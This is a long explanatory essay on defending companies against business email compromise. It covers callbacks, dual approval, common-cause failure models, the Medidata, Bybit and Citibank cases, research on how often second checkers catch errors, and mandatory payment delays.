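Staff may also skip the call. The Association for Financial Professionals describes several incidents in which teams bypassed the callback or asked for confirmation by email, sometimes in the same thread as the original request. In another incident, a fraudster posing as a company's banking partner phoned using the bank's legitimate number, and the company discovered the fraud by contacting the bank independently. Calling the bank on a known number is therefore safer than trusting an incoming call that shows the same number.

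Email authentication would have done little in the SEC's cases because the criminals used look-alike domains and suppliers' hijacked accounts. *Semantic Superiority vs. Forensic Efficiency* (2025) notes that both can pass the checks.

A payee-name check, which British banks call Confirmation of Payee, tests the destination of the payment instead of the message. The bank compares the name the payer entered with the name on the receiving account, and warns the payer before the money leaves if they differ. This is well suited to the supplier fraud, where the payment is genuine except for the account.

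Checking the payee's name against the account does much less against a fake executive, who can tell the clerk to pay whatever company owns the account, so that the names match. A criminal posing as a supplier can also prepare the clerk for a mismatch, for example by claiming that a finance company now collects the supplier's debts. If the bank only issues a warning, the clerk can ignore it. The check also needs the receiving bank to take part, which limits its use in cases like the SEC's, where the money went abroad.

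Passcodes avoid some of these problems, because a criminal with a look-alike domain will not know the code. They fail if the two parties agreed on the code by email and the criminal has been reading the mailbox. Neither a passcode nor a callback helps when the chief executive has been deceived.

### How far the evidence goes

Most of what is known about BEC comes from frauds that succeeded. The SEC investigated nine companies because they had lost money, and Arup became famous for the same reason. A company that received the same emails but whose second approver refused to pay would have had no loss to investigate, so it would not appear in the SEC's report. These cases show how a control can fail, but not how often, because they leave out the attacks it stopped.

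The FBI's BEC total of $3.05 billion gives a reasonable idea of the size of the problem, but it is a poor guide to the share of attacks that get past approval. Companies have little reason to tell the police about an email that a clerk deleted, and the total can include individuals, such as someone who wires a house deposit to a fake lawyer. The figures also depend on people choosing to file a complaint. Some people file twice, and the bureau may revise the type of crime or the loss as it learns more.

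Surveys also cover failed attempts. In the Association for Financial Professionals survey, BEC affected 74% of organisations in 2025. An organisation that received a fake invoice and threw it away can count as affected, so this figure doesn't measure how often callbacks and sign-offs failed. The survey's ratings of how well controls work are opinions from treasury staff, who often run those controls. The association sent the survey to its members and prospective members, and 59% of the respondents' organisations had annual revenue of at least $1 billion, so the results may be quite different for a small firm with one bookkeeper.

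Comparing companies that use a control with companies that don't would not reliably show whether the control prevents losses. With 94% of organisations using callbacks, a sample of 465 contains only about 28 that do not. Larger companies are also attacked more often. In the same survey, 81% of organisations with revenue of at least $1 billion reported attempted or actual payments fraud of some kind, against 67% of smaller ones. Among those that experienced fraud, 66% of the larger organisations lost money, compared with 48% of the smaller ones. The association credits the larger organisations with stronger systems for detecting fraud and recovering money, so a simple comparison would make good controls appear to cause losses.

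Researchers who build fraud detectors have trouble finding realistic data. The dataset in *Semantic Superiority vs. Forensic Efficiency* was 52.7% artificial examples and included emails from the energy company Enron, written in 2001 and 2002. The paper acknowledges that a full evaluation would need data from long-term use in real companies.

A randomised trial could answer some of these questions. For example, a bank might switch on a one-day hold for new payees for a randomly chosen half of its business customers, then compare the two groups' losses after a year. Nobody appears to have published such a trial for BEC. It would need a very large number of customers because serious losses are rare at any one company, and the bank would have to explain to the other half why it had left them without the hold.

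## Dual control: requiring two people to act

One of the nine companies in the SEC's report required two people to authorise a wire payment and still sent money to criminals. Whether a third approver would have helped depends on how that person would have heard about the payment and what they would have checked.

### From request to release

Suppose the bank enforces dual control. The clerk logs in and enters the payee, the account number and the amount. The bank stores the payment without sending it and notifies an approver, who logs in with a different key, reads the details, and approves or refuses. The bank then checks that the approver is on its list, that the approver is not also the clerk, and that nobody has altered the payment in the meantime. If someone corrects the account number after the approval, the approver has to look at the payment again.

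If the approver does nothing, the money stays where it is. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, recommends that systems refuse access unless there is a reason to permit it. A mistake in such a system tends to block something legitimate, so people notice it quickly, whereas a mistake in a system that permits everything not explicitly forbidden can go unnoticed.

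The tutorial also describes dual control, under the name "separation of privilege". A lock that needs two keys is more robust than a lock that needs one, because different people or organisations can hold the keys, and then "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to open it. Saltzer and Schroeder credit the computer scientist Roger Needham with pointing out in 1973 that this idea, which banks already used for safe-deposit boxes, also applied to computers.

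The claim holds when a criminal deceives only one keyholder. But a criminal can tell both the same lie, and that single deception may well be enough.

### Two keys, a checker, or a pool of approvers

In American missile silos, two people must turn their keys at nearly the same time. The keys are too far apart for one person to turn both, according to The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule*.

Nuclear rules also cover what the two people must be able to do. Under the U.S. Air Force's *DAFI91-101* (2020), an instruction on nuclear weapons safety, each member of a two-person team must know the task's safety requirements, be able to detect an incorrect act promptly, and take immediate steps to stop it. Two people with only interim certification cannot form a team. During some maintenance at missile sites, two combination locks secure an entrance, and nobody may know both combinations. The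 crew may depart from the two-person rule in an emergency that immediately threatens people or the weapon, but must report it. A war exercise doesn't count as an emergency.

The Air Force's stated aim for the two-person rule is to prevent a *lone* individual from doing something wrong. The rule gives little protection against a false order sent to both officers, because they rely on the same source of information. For safety design, the instruction treats targeting data that arrive through national command channels as valid on receipt, so a separate safeguard has to keep false data out of those channels.

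Payment offices more often have people act in sequence. A "maker" enters the payment and a "checker" approves it later. They don't have to be in the same building, and the checker has time to look things up. But the checker sees a finished payment with a colleague's name on it, and may assume the colleague has already verified the details.

A company can also require approval from any *k* of *n* people, such as any two of five. This mainly helps with absences. If a company has only two approvers and each is away one day in ten, both are available on about 81% of days. With five approvers, at least two are available on more than 99.9% of days. Multisignature cryptocurrency wallets work this way. Radiant Capital, a cryptocurrency lender, had 11 signers and required signatures from any three, according to Blockaid's *How to Prevent the Next $1.5B Bybit Hack*. Attackers compromised three of the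 signers and took over the company's lending business. Having 11 signers made it easier to find three, but it also gave the attackers more people to target.

### How often a lie fools both approvers

Suppose a forged request fools any one approver 20% of the time. This figure is invented, and the next section covers how well second checkers do in practice. If the approvers are independent, meaning that fooling one doesn't change the chance of fooling the other, the chance that the request fools both is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, or 4%.

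Common-cause failures also affect backup equipment, as when one flood disables two pumps. Rausand and Lundteigen note in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* that the nuclear industry led work on such failures, with guidance dating to 1975.

The simplest way to include shared causes is the beta-factor model. It divides each component's probability of failure, *p*, into two parts. A fraction β comes from causes that affect every component, and the rest comes from causes that affect only one. When the shared cause occurs, all the components fail together, as PTC's *Beta Factor Model* explains. For two approvers this gives

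P(both fooled) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)².

The shared cause might be an email to both approvers, or a hijacked account that both use to confirm payments. If it accounts for half of each approver's 20% chance of being fooled, the request fools both about 11% of the time (0.1 + 0.1² = 0.11), nearly three times as often as if they were independent.

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Two approvers, both needed | Three approvers, all needed |
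|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% | 0.8% |
| 0.1 | 5.2% | 2.6% |
| 0.5 | 11.0% | 10.1% |
| 1 | 20.0% | 20.0% |

When half the risk is shared, a third approver only reduces the figure from 11% to about 10%. Even a hundred approvers would not bring it below 10%, because the shared cause fools all of them at once. Keeping two approvers and reducing β from 0.5 to 0.1 would halve the figure, to about 5%. A company that can afford only one improvement should therefore usually find out what its two approvers have in common before it hires a third.

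The model is crude because the shared cause affects either everyone or no one, so it can't represent an email that fools three approvers out of five. Risk assessments for commercial nuclear plants mostly use more detailed models, according to *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The limitation hardly matters with only two approvers, since they can only fail separately or together.

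A more serious problem is that a criminal can look for a lie that will work on both approvers, whereas nobody chooses which pumps will fail together. An estimate of β from past mistakes could therefore be much too low for a deliberate attack. The approvers can also influence each other. The textbook *Risk Assessment* calls it "positive dependency" when one component's failure makes another's more likely. This happens when a checker relaxes on seeing the maker's name, even if the criminal never contacts the checker.

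### When an attacker can keep asking

Suppose now that any two of five approvers can release a payment, and that each independently has a 20% chance of being fooled. A criminal can approach all five, and approvers who refuse don't warn the others. The chance that the criminal fools none of them is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The chance of fooling exactly one is 5 × 0.2 × 0.8⁴, or about 41%. That leaves about a 26% chance that the criminal fools two or more and gets the payment released.

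The company's two-person rule makes the fraud more likely to succeed than it would be with a single approver, whom the criminal would fool 20% of the time.

If the first refusal stops the payment for good, the criminal must fool the first two people they approach, and the chance of success returns to 4%. Partial measures also help, since the criminal succeeds about 10% of the time if each refusal has an even chance of ending the attempt.

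If any three of 11 people can approve an action, as at Radiant, the same calculation gives about 38%, assuming refusals have no effect. Requiring approval from three named people would give 0.8%. The attack on Radiant used malware, so these figures don't estimate its actual risk, but they show how much a large pool of approvers can reduce protection.

A company can keep the pool of approvers to cover absences without letting anyone search it for a person willing to say yes. The payment system could choose two approvers for each payment and replace one who is on holiday, but never one who has refused. The system should make the choice because, if the same two managers sign everything, a criminal who has read the company's email may know who they are.

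### Three approvals from one email at Medidata

Medidata, which provides software for clinical trials, required several people to act, and they did so on a bank system, but the company still lost $4.77 million. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York explained how in *Medidata Solutions, Inc. v. Federal Insurance Co* (2017).

In the summer of 2014, Medidata told its finance staff that it might make an acquisition and that they should be ready to help with urgent transactions. On 16 September Alicia Evans, who processed travel and entertainment expenses, received an email that appeared to come from the company's president. According to the email, an acquisition was nearly complete, the matter was strictly confidential, and a lawyer named Michael Meyer would contact her. She replied that she would make it a priority.

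A man calling himself Meyer phoned the same day and demanded a wire transfer. Evans told him that she needed an email from the president requesting it, and approval from both vice president Ho Chin and director of revenue Josh Schwartz. The procedure was sensible, but by explaining it she told the caller what he still needed.

Evans, Chin and Schwartz then received a group email in the president's name. The writer said that Evans would file the wire and asked the two managers to sign off. Evans entered the payment in Chase Bank's online system, using the account details from Meyer. Schwartz and Chin each logged in and approved it, and $4,770,226 left the company's account.

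The bank's records would have shown nothing wrong, because the right people had approved the payment using their own logins. But all three had relied on the same forged email. Gmail had made it more convincing by matching the address in the "From" line to Medidata's staff profiles and adding the president's name and photograph. Anyone who forged the address would have got the photograph automatically, so it wasn't further evidence that the email was real, though it may have looked like it.

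Two days later, Meyer asked for another transfer. Evans entered it and Schwartz approved it, but Chin noticed something odd about the address in the "Reply-To" field, which determines where replies go. He spoke to Evans, and she wrote a new email to the president instead of replying to the old one. The president said he hadn't requested either transfer.

The rule worked this time because the payment needed both managers' approval and Chin had doubts. If one approval had been enough, Schwartz's would have released the money. But Chin had approved the first payment only two days earlier, so the company was lucky that he looked at that field when he did.

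Medidata's insurer refused to cover the loss, partly because the company's own employees had authorised the transfer. The district court ruled for Medidata because a fraudster had tricked the employees into consenting. In *Medidata Solutions Inc. v. Federal Insurance Company* (2018), the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld the judgment, which was worth $5.84 million with interest. The insurer had argued that the fraudster's emails didn't directly cause the loss, since employees had to act before any money moved, but the appeal judges did not think those actions broke the causal link. They were interpreting an insurance policy, not assessing Medidata's controls, but an engineer would probably have agreed about the cause.

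### A false display at Bybit

Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, kept a large reserve in a multisignature wallet that required three signatures. Curvegrid's *The ByBit Safe{Wallet} Hack* (2025) puts the number of authorised signers at six. On 21 February 2025, Bybit's signers approved what looked like a routine transfer between the company's own wallets. The transaction they signed gave thieves control of the reserve. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea in *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025).

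The thieves got the signatures they needed without stealing the signers' keys. According to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*, they deceived a developer at Safe{Wallet}, the outside supplier whose web page Bybit used to approve transfers, and then altered the page's code. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025) explain in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* that the altered page worked normally for other customers. When one of Bybit's signers approved the routine transfer, the page sent a different transaction to be signed. It then restored the original details, so the next signer probably saw the routine transfer as well.

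Each signer could also check the transaction on the signing device. CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis* reports that Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, who signed last, said afterwards that he had not checked the details there. Checking might not have helped much. Rivas and colleagues show that the false transaction would have looked similar to the real one even on a device that displayed the details, because much of the data was unreadable to people. Some devices don't display the details at all. Bybit had also approved a legitimate transaction of a similar type the month before, and few people will reliably decode a long string of characters when nothing seems wrong.

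At Medidata, the approvers could see the real payment but believed a false reason for it. At Bybit, the company did intend to move its funds, but the approvers saw a false version of the transaction. Calling a colleague would have exposed the fraud at Medidata, but at Bybit the colleague would have confirmed that a transfer was due.

Requiring all six signatures would probably not have stopped the attack on Bybit either. Zhou said every signer saw the same falsified page, with the correct address and what looked like the correct data. In the beta-factor model, β was close to 1 for this attack.

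Rivas and colleagues suggest two changes that would not have relied on what the signers could see. Bybit could have run its own service to test each transaction against fixed rules before it went ahead. It could also have used a simpler wallet that could only make ordinary transfers. The thieves used a more powerful function that let outside code change how the wallet worked, and a wallet without that function would have been much harder to take over this way.

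The Wilson Center recommends previewing each transaction's effects before anyone signs and delaying large withdrawals. The preview would have to come from a separate system, since thieves who control the approval page can also falsify a preview shown there.

### What makes two approvals independent

Before relying on a second approver, a company can look for any single lie, stolen account or altered computer that would deceive both approvers, as an email did at Medidata and a web page did at Bybit. It can then change the procedure so that the approvers no longer share that weakness.

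The approvers should hear about the payment by different routes. The clerk may start with an email, but the bank should notify the second approver directly. That approver should give no weight to messages about the payment from the person requesting it, or from an executive who happens to write at the same moment. A criminal can send such messages, as at Medidata. Out-of-band checks can still share a weakness. If both approvers look up the president's number in the same online directory, a criminal who can edit that directory can answer both calls.

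Different routes don't help if a fake lawyer has deceived the chief executive, so the approvers also need separate evidence about whether the payment makes sense. For the clerk's €480,000, one approver could ring the law firm's switchboard and ask whether the firm is handling the acquisition. The other could check with a board member who has not dealt with the lawyer. The criminal would then have to deceive two people who know different things. The Air Force's requirement that each person understand the task matters here because an approver who has never seen an acquisition payment may not know what evidence to ask for. Two copies of the same AI model could have a similar weakness, since a message that misleads one may well mislead the other.

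Each approver also needs to see the real action, as the bank or wallet will carry it out. For a payment, this means the payee, account number and amount in plain words, on a display that neither the requester nor a shared supplier can alter. The approval should cover only those details, so that changing any of them makes it invalid. Saltzer and Schroeder's related advice is to minimise the machinery that all users share and depend on. Two approvers who read a transaction with different software are more likely to notice when one of the programs is wrong. If an action is too complicated to describe in a few words, it may be safer to exclude it from the system than to ask people to approve it on trust.

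Finally, one approver's refusal should stop the payment, and the system should show that refusal to anyone who considers the same payment later. The system also has to recognise the payment if someone cancels and re-enters it with a slightly different amount. Otherwise the requester can keep trying until two people approve it, and the 4% in the earlier example becomes 26%.

Requiring two approvals will also stop some genuine payments. If each approver wrongly refuses 1% of them, an office with 10,000 genuine payments a year will stop about 200, or roughly four a week. Someone other than the requester has to review these. If one reviewer could overrule both approvers, a criminal would need to fool only that person, so overturning a refusal should require new evidence and the agreement of two people.

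## How much a second checker catches in practice

In several checking experiments, a second checker missed more than half of the errors. An approver who let through only one false request in five would be doing well by the standards of people in such experiments.

### Double-checking medicines in hospitals

Some of the best evidence comes from hospitals, because nurses check thousands of doses and each dose has a written order. A researcher who compares the dose with the order can count errors that everyone on the ward missed. Missed errors are much harder to count in payments, where an undetected fraud looks like an ordinary invoice.

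Between April and September 2016, trained observers followed 298 nurses at a children's hospital in Sydney as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. The hospital required a second nurse to check most medicines independently, meaning the first nurse was not to tell the second what to expect. A detailed written policy with a flow chart explained this. A reviewer later compared the observers' notes with the patients' records without knowing which doses a second nurse had checked.

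The policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses, and nurses did it independently for 36 of them. For another 3,296 (92.5%), the first nurse gave the second at least one of the details to be checked, which researchers call a primed check. A nurse who hears "this is four milligrams, can you check it?" looks for a four and is likely to see one. The other 231 doses had an incomplete check or none.

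The primed checks made little difference. The reviewer counted 72 errors per 100 doses with a double-check and 71 per 100 without. The count included departures from hospital policy and manufacturers' instructions, so an error wasn't necessarily dangerous. After adjustment for differences between the nurses, patients and wards, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a double-check. The margin of uncertainty ran from 35% lower to 21% higher, so a modest benefit is possible. The 36 independent checks were too few to show whether the independence required by the policy helps.

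Nurses could also ask for a second check when the policy didn't require one, and did so for 416 of 1,577 doses. The error rate was 29 per 100 doses with a check and 37 without, a difference that remained significant after adjustment. Nurses with less than two years' experience were more likely to ask. Perhaps they asked when they were unsure, which gave the colleague a specific question to answer. But nurses who asked were also less likely to be multitasking, so they may have been taking more care.

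The other research on medicines is thin. A systematic search of studies published up to October 2018 found 13 usable ones, three of them good, and none of the 13 measured harm to patients. In one of the good studies, at a Finnish hospital, the odds of an error were 56% lower when nurses double-checked. In another, researchers gave 43 pairs of nurses a simulated patient and planted a wrong dose and a wrong drug. Every pair in the double-check group caught the wrong drug, compared with 54% in the single-check group, but only 33% caught the wrong dose, compared with 9%. The comparison is not quite fair, because the double-check group handled insulin and the single-check group handled a sedative, and nurses may be more careful with insulin anyway.

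The largest trial covered 129,234 doses on three Australian wards for older patients. Double-checking reduced recorded errors from 2.98 to 2.12 per 1,000 doses, so nurses made roughly 1,160 second checks for each error they avoided. The researchers relied on charts and voluntary incident reports, which miss most errors, so the true reduction could have been larger.

Double-checks can also fail in emergencies. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* recorded 29 errors that staff made before the double-check and could still have caught. All 29 reached the patient, even though the nurses' check included the incorrect step in 14 of them.

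The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a US patient-safety organisation, accepts that good studies are scarce but argues in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them* that hospitals should keep using independent checks judiciously. That is reasonable, since hardly anyone has tested independent checks on real wards, but two signatures on a form don't show that a check was independent. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* makes the same point about records, and lists interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse among the reasons checks go wrong. A payment office has the same problem if its records show only that two people clicked "approve".

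### Two people monitoring the same system

People tend to put less effort into a shared task than they would alone, which psychologists call social loafing. For example, they tend to clap more quietly and pull less hard on a rope in a group. Adding a second checker could therefore make the first one less careful.

Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, tested whether people check less when they believe a partner is also checking. In a simulated control room for a chemical plant, 36 people monitored an automated controller while doing two other jobs, and they could check each of its 144 decisions against the raw data. Some worked alone. The researchers told the others that a partner was monitoring the same controller and that only the team's result would count. People who worked alone fully checked about 112 decisions on average, while those told they had a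 partner fully checked about 85.

Together, two partners covered 125 decisions, 11% more than one person working alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. With so few participants, the experiment couldn't rule out a small benefit from the second person. The controller made no mistakes, so the experiment measured how hard people looked, not what they would have caught.

*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) describes two further experiments in which the automation did fail. People who shared the monitoring and expected only a team evaluation each found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the combined team did no better than one person. In another group, pairs who expected individual feedback after the experiment each monitored about as well as people working alone, and together they found more failures than one person did.

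In an earlier experiment, which Skitka reported in *Automation*, 144 students flew a simple aircraft simulator, 48 of them alone and the rest in pairs. An automated aid told them when to respond to gauges and map positions. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right. The aid failed to announce six events and gave six false instructions. On average, crews missed 1.85 of the unannounced events and obeyed 3.25 of the false instructions. Pairs did no better than students working alone.

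This is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking it against other information. Training the students that they must verify the aid's instructions made no significant difference, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" beside each one. Students who had the two kinds of error explained to them beforehand obeyed fewer false instructions, 2.59 on average compared with 3.84 after the normal training. The second crew member also had multiplication problems to work through and could not press the buttons, which put the pairs at a disadvantage, though many managers who approve payments have other work to do too.

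Pairs did much better in a later experiment, reported in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024). Sixty people searched blurred images for a rare letter E among similar-looking Fs, a task meant to resemble reading mammograms. Some worked alone, while others believed they were the first or second inspector in a team. Neither inspector saw the other's marks. People working alone found 40% of the targets. When Cymek combined the results of first and second inspectors, the pairs had found 71%, slightly more than expected from two people working independently. Pairs also raised more false alarms, but only three in 320 images.

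In a second experiment with 57 people, the second inspectors saw marks they believed came from their partner. The marks were correct for three-quarters of the session and then stopped, although nine targets remained. The second inspectors found about three of the nine, roughly as many as people working alone. They had spent less time on each image than the first inspectors but were still searching.

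So a second checker does not always loaf. The people in the letter search had only one task, and Cymek suggests that loafing may be worse when people are busy with several. Other studies that Cymek reviews fit this only partly. In one, people whose only task was proofreading a document spent less time and missed more errors when a highly reliable colleague had already read it, but not when the colleague was less reliable. This is a problem for a payment office, because a second approver is most likely to relax when the first clerk is nearly always right.

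### Three approvals and no criminal at Citibank

On 11 August 2020, Citibank meant to pay about $7.8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon, but instead sent them nearly $900 million of its own money.

Citibank administered Revlon's loan. The bank's software made it difficult to pay the interest alone, so staff entered the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan and tried to divert the principal to an internal bank account. This required entering the account's number in three fields, but the contractor who entered the payment filled in only one. The second contractor who checked the entry and the Citibank manager who gave final approval also believed that one field was enough.

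The software warned that money was about to leave Citibank but did not show the amount. The staff expected the interest to leave, so the warning did not seem unusual. They discovered the mistake the next day. Some lenders returned the money, but others kept about $500 million, and Citibank fought them in court until an appeals court ruled in its favour in 2022.

The three approvers shared a mistaken belief about the software, which was enough to defeat all three approvals, just as one forged email was at Medidata. Nobody had lied to them or rushed them with a story about a secret deal. A fourth person with the same training would probably have approved the payment too. A screen showing the total leaving the bank might have stopped it, because even someone who didn't understand the software could tell $900 million from $7.8 million. A limit on payments from Citibank's own funds might also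 have stopped it.

### Sagan's case against adding guards

In 2004 the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that hiring more guards could make nuclear sites less secure. One reason is that the guards may share a weakness, such as a faulty alarm they all rely on. A new guard may also be working for the attackers, and each guard may shirk, leaving the work to the others. Managers who feel safer may also take risks they would otherwise avoid.

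Sagan illustrated the effect of shirking with a calculation, which Cymek and colleagues summarise. If each added person makes everyone about 15% less reliable, teams of two or three do better than one person, but larger teams eventually do worse. In the table's similar, invented example, one guard alone stops 90% of intruders, and each extra guard lowers every guard's rate by 15 percentage points. The guards are otherwise independent.

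| Guards | Each guard stops | At least one guard stops |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 75% | 94% |
| 3 | 60% | 94% |
| 4 | 45% | 91% |
| 5 | 30% | 83% |

If each guard's vigilance drops 15 points with every added colleague, a third guard adds nothing and five guards are worse than one. Nobody knows whether vigilance drops that much each time. In the control-room experiment, the share of decisions that people checked fell by about 19 points, from 78% to 59%, when they had one partner, but no comparable figures exist for a fourth or fifth guard.

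A second approver can also make a payment office overconfident. Suppose an office hires one and, because two people now look at everything, raises its limit from €50,000 to €500,000 per payment. Even if the chance of a forged request succeeding falls from 20% to 11%, the expected loss from each forged request for the maximum amount rises from €10,000 to €55,000.

The usual reply is that these problems come from poor design, not the number of people. Approvers can use different sources of information so that they share fewer weaknesses. Individual feedback largely eliminated the loafing in *Redundant Automation Monitoring*. A company can avoid overconfidence by keeping its limits unchanged until it has measured what the second approver catches.

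This reply is mostly right for payments. Sagan's point about treacherous guards depends on what one person can do alone. An armed guard can do harm without help, so every new guard adds some risk, but a dishonest approver who needs another person's consent can only block payments. The exception is a large pool of approvers like Radiant's, where each new member adds risk.

### Do two people take bribes less than one?

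Requiring a second checker should make bribery harder, because a briber has to pay two people and either might report it. Economists have tested this with games played for real money, in which players can gain from a corrupt deal at others' expense.

*Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011) found that corrupt behaviour increased when two people had to decide together. The messages that partners exchanged suggest why. Arguments for making money tended to win out over concern for others, and could persuade someone who would have hesitated alone.

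Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019), in *Do two bribe less than one?*, found that adding a second person had no effect when people played once and reduced bribes when they played repeatedly. But the pair in their game offered the bribe, so the result is weak evidence about two officials tempted to accept one. Horten, in *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four Eyes Principle*, counts three such experiments, of which two found more corruption with a second person and one found less.

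Laboratory players don't risk their jobs or prison, so these results don't show that a two-person rule increases corruption in a bank. They are still a reason to be careful about how approvers reach a decision, because two people who talk it over and give one answer can persuade each other to do something dishonest. It is safer for each to decide separately and for the payment system to assign the pairs, so that a corrupt employee can't pick a willing partner.

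### From honest mistakes to deliberate lies

The medication and monitoring studies concern honest mistakes, and none of them included an opponent who could study the checker and adapt. Their findings about effort probably apply to fraud too, because a manager who relaxes when a reliable clerk has already looked at a payment will do so whether the account number is a typing error or a criminal's. A criminal can also prime the second approver by telling them what the payment is for before the bank does.

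The rates at which people catch errors carry over less well. A nurse can compare the syringe with an order that is usually right, and nobody chose the wrong dose to look convincing. A second approver who checks a doctored supplier invoice can compare every document correctly and still approve the fraud. If two-thirds of nurse pairs can miss a wrong dose that nobody disguised, a company shouldn't expect its approvers to catch most good forgeries by looking at them.

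On the other hand, an approver knows where to look for fraud, because it usually needs a new payee or changed bank details, while an honest mistake can be anywhere in a payment.

### Making the second check worth having

The most obvious improvement is to hide the first person's answer from the second. Asking an approver "is this account number correct?" primes them, just as the nurses in Sydney were primed. The bank could instead ask the approver to enter the number from the supplier's file, without seeing what the clerk typed, and compare the two. This works only if the approver doesn't copy the number from the same forged invoice. At Citibank, it would have helped if the final approver had written down how much money should leave the bank and the software had compared that figure with the real total.

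The evidence for hiding the first checker's answer from the second is suggestive but not strong. Cymek found no clear advantage in the letter search. In the final part of the session, pairs found about 70% of the targets when the second inspector saw no marks and 67% when the second inspector had seen marks earlier. In an earlier multitasking experiment, people who could see a reliable partner's ratings cut their own checking substantially, while those who couldn't see the ratings did not. This evidence is probably enough to justify hiding the answer where an office can do so easily.

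Approvers should answer for their own decisions as well as the team's, but telling them so is not enough. In an experiment by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, reported in *Automation bias*, telling airline pilots that they were accountable did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check more, but that comparison was made after the experiment, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable. Students did make fewer errors in a study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick when the researchers held them accountable for accuracy or for overall performance. An office that praises approvers for clearing the queue by noon holds them accountable for speed instead. It would do better to show each approver, privately and regularly, which false requests they let through.

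Second checks also need to be few enough for people to do properly. The Sydney nurses' checks took 6.4 minutes each on average, or about 133 hours of nursing time a day across the hospital. At 6.4 minutes each, an office with 10,000 payments a year would spend nearly 1,070 hours on second checks. If 300 of those payments went to new or changed accounts, spending half an hour on each of the 300, including a telephone call to the supplier, would take 150 hours a year.

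Checking only the 300 payments to new or changed accounts also makes fraud more common among the payments people review, which helps because people tend to miss things they seldom see. If ten of the 10,000 payments are fraudulent and all ten go to new or changed accounts, an approver who reviews every payment sees one fraud per 1,000, while an approver who reviews only the 300 sees one per 30. The office would still need a limit on payments to existing accounts, in case one of those was fraudulent.

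Even one in 30 may be too rare to keep someone alert, and an approver who misses a fraud may not find out for months. Airports deal with a similar problem by inserting images of weapons into X-ray pictures of real luggage. A company could send its approvers forged invoices and fake requests to change bank details, provided the payment system stops them before any money leaves. These tests would give approvers something to find and give the company the individual results it needs to hold each approver accountable.

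A company could measure how often its two approvers fail together by sending both the same false payment requests. Suppose it sends 100 and each approver misses 20. If they fail independently, both should miss about four of the same requests. If both miss 11, about half of each approver's failures probably have a shared cause. A hundred tests give only a rough estimate, and they cover only the lies that the company thought of. Approvers must also treat every suspicious request as a real fraud attempt, or a criminal could get a payment released by telling them it was a test.

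## Mandatory delays: making time for someone else to notice

A second approver sees the same payment as the first, and often the same documents, so a good forgery can get past both. A mandatory delay gives people who weren't asked to approve the payment time to notice a problem. Medidata's president could have stopped the company's first transfer by saying he hadn't requested it, but nobody asked him until two days after the money left.

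Suppose the clerk's bank holds every first payment to a new account for 24 hours. The hold starts when the second approver releases the €480,000. The bank then uses contact details it already has to notify people who took no part in the conversation, such as the real chief executive, the finance director and the auditor. Any one of them can cancel the payment. If nobody does, the bank sends the money when the 24 hours are up.

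A delayed payment goes through unless an outsider objects in time, whereas a payment under dual control needs an approver to act. A delay therefore takes little work to run, because people have to act only when something is wrong. However, a bad payment will also go through if the notification is lost or the outsider is on holiday for the week.

During the wait, the clerk may calm down once the criminal's deadline has passed, or someone else may supply a fact the clerk lacked, such as that there is no acquisition. Meanwhile the money is still in the company's account, so one cancellation can save all of it. But the delay helps only if someone reconsiders or learns something new.

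### A vault the cashier could not open

Banks adopted delays in the 1870s to deal with kidnapping. Safes had become hard to break into at night, so robbers went after the people who knew the combinations. They followed a bank official home, broke in after midnight and threatened him until he gave them the combination, sometimes burning his feet with a lamp, according to a 1938 newspaper article in Papers Past, a New Zealand archive.

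In 1873 the American locksmith James Sargent built a time lock from lock parts and two kitchen clocks. He fitted it to a bank vault in Morrison, Illinois, in May 1874, according to Safeguard Safes' *The origins of the S&G time lock*. A time lock keeps a safe shut for a set period, such as Friday evening to Monday morning, during which even the right combination won't open it. Invention & Technology's *The Glory Of American Locks* traces earlier versions to 1831, but bankers were reluctant to buy a lock that also kept them out, until kidnappings changed their minds.

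Threatening the cashier was now useless, because the cashier couldn't open the vault either. My Time Machines' *Sargent & Greenleaf, Rochester, New York* points out that banks could also share the combination more safely, since an employee who knew it could not come back at night and use it. A payment hold protects the clerk in the same way, if nobody the criminal can reach can shorten it. If Medidata's Alicia Evans had been able to tell the caller that the bank held all such payments for a day and that nobody at the company could change this, he would have had nothing more to ask her for.

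In 1876 robbers attacked a bank in Northfield, Minnesota, and the acting cashier, Joseph Lee Heywood, told them that the time lock prevented him from opening the safe. OCC's *Attack on Northfield National Bank*, a history from the US bank regulator, reports that the safe was unlocked, but the robbers believed him and never tried the door. They took $26.70 and left $15,000, but they killed Heywood. A time lock can protect the cashier only if robbers know about it before they arrive, which is a reason for a company to be open about its payment holds.

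Burglars who could no longer coerce an official went back to attacking the safe, this time with dynamite. Criminals who face a hold on wire transfers will probably look for a payment method without one.

### The chance that a fraud outlasts the delay

A simple model shows what the length of the delay has to be compared with. Let T be the length of the delay, and suppose that people outside the deceived group notice frauds at a constant rate λ. In any short interval dt, the chance that one of them notices is λdt, however long the fraud has already gone unseen. The fraud survives the delay only if it gets through every one of these intervals, which gives

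P(fraud survives) = e^(−λT).

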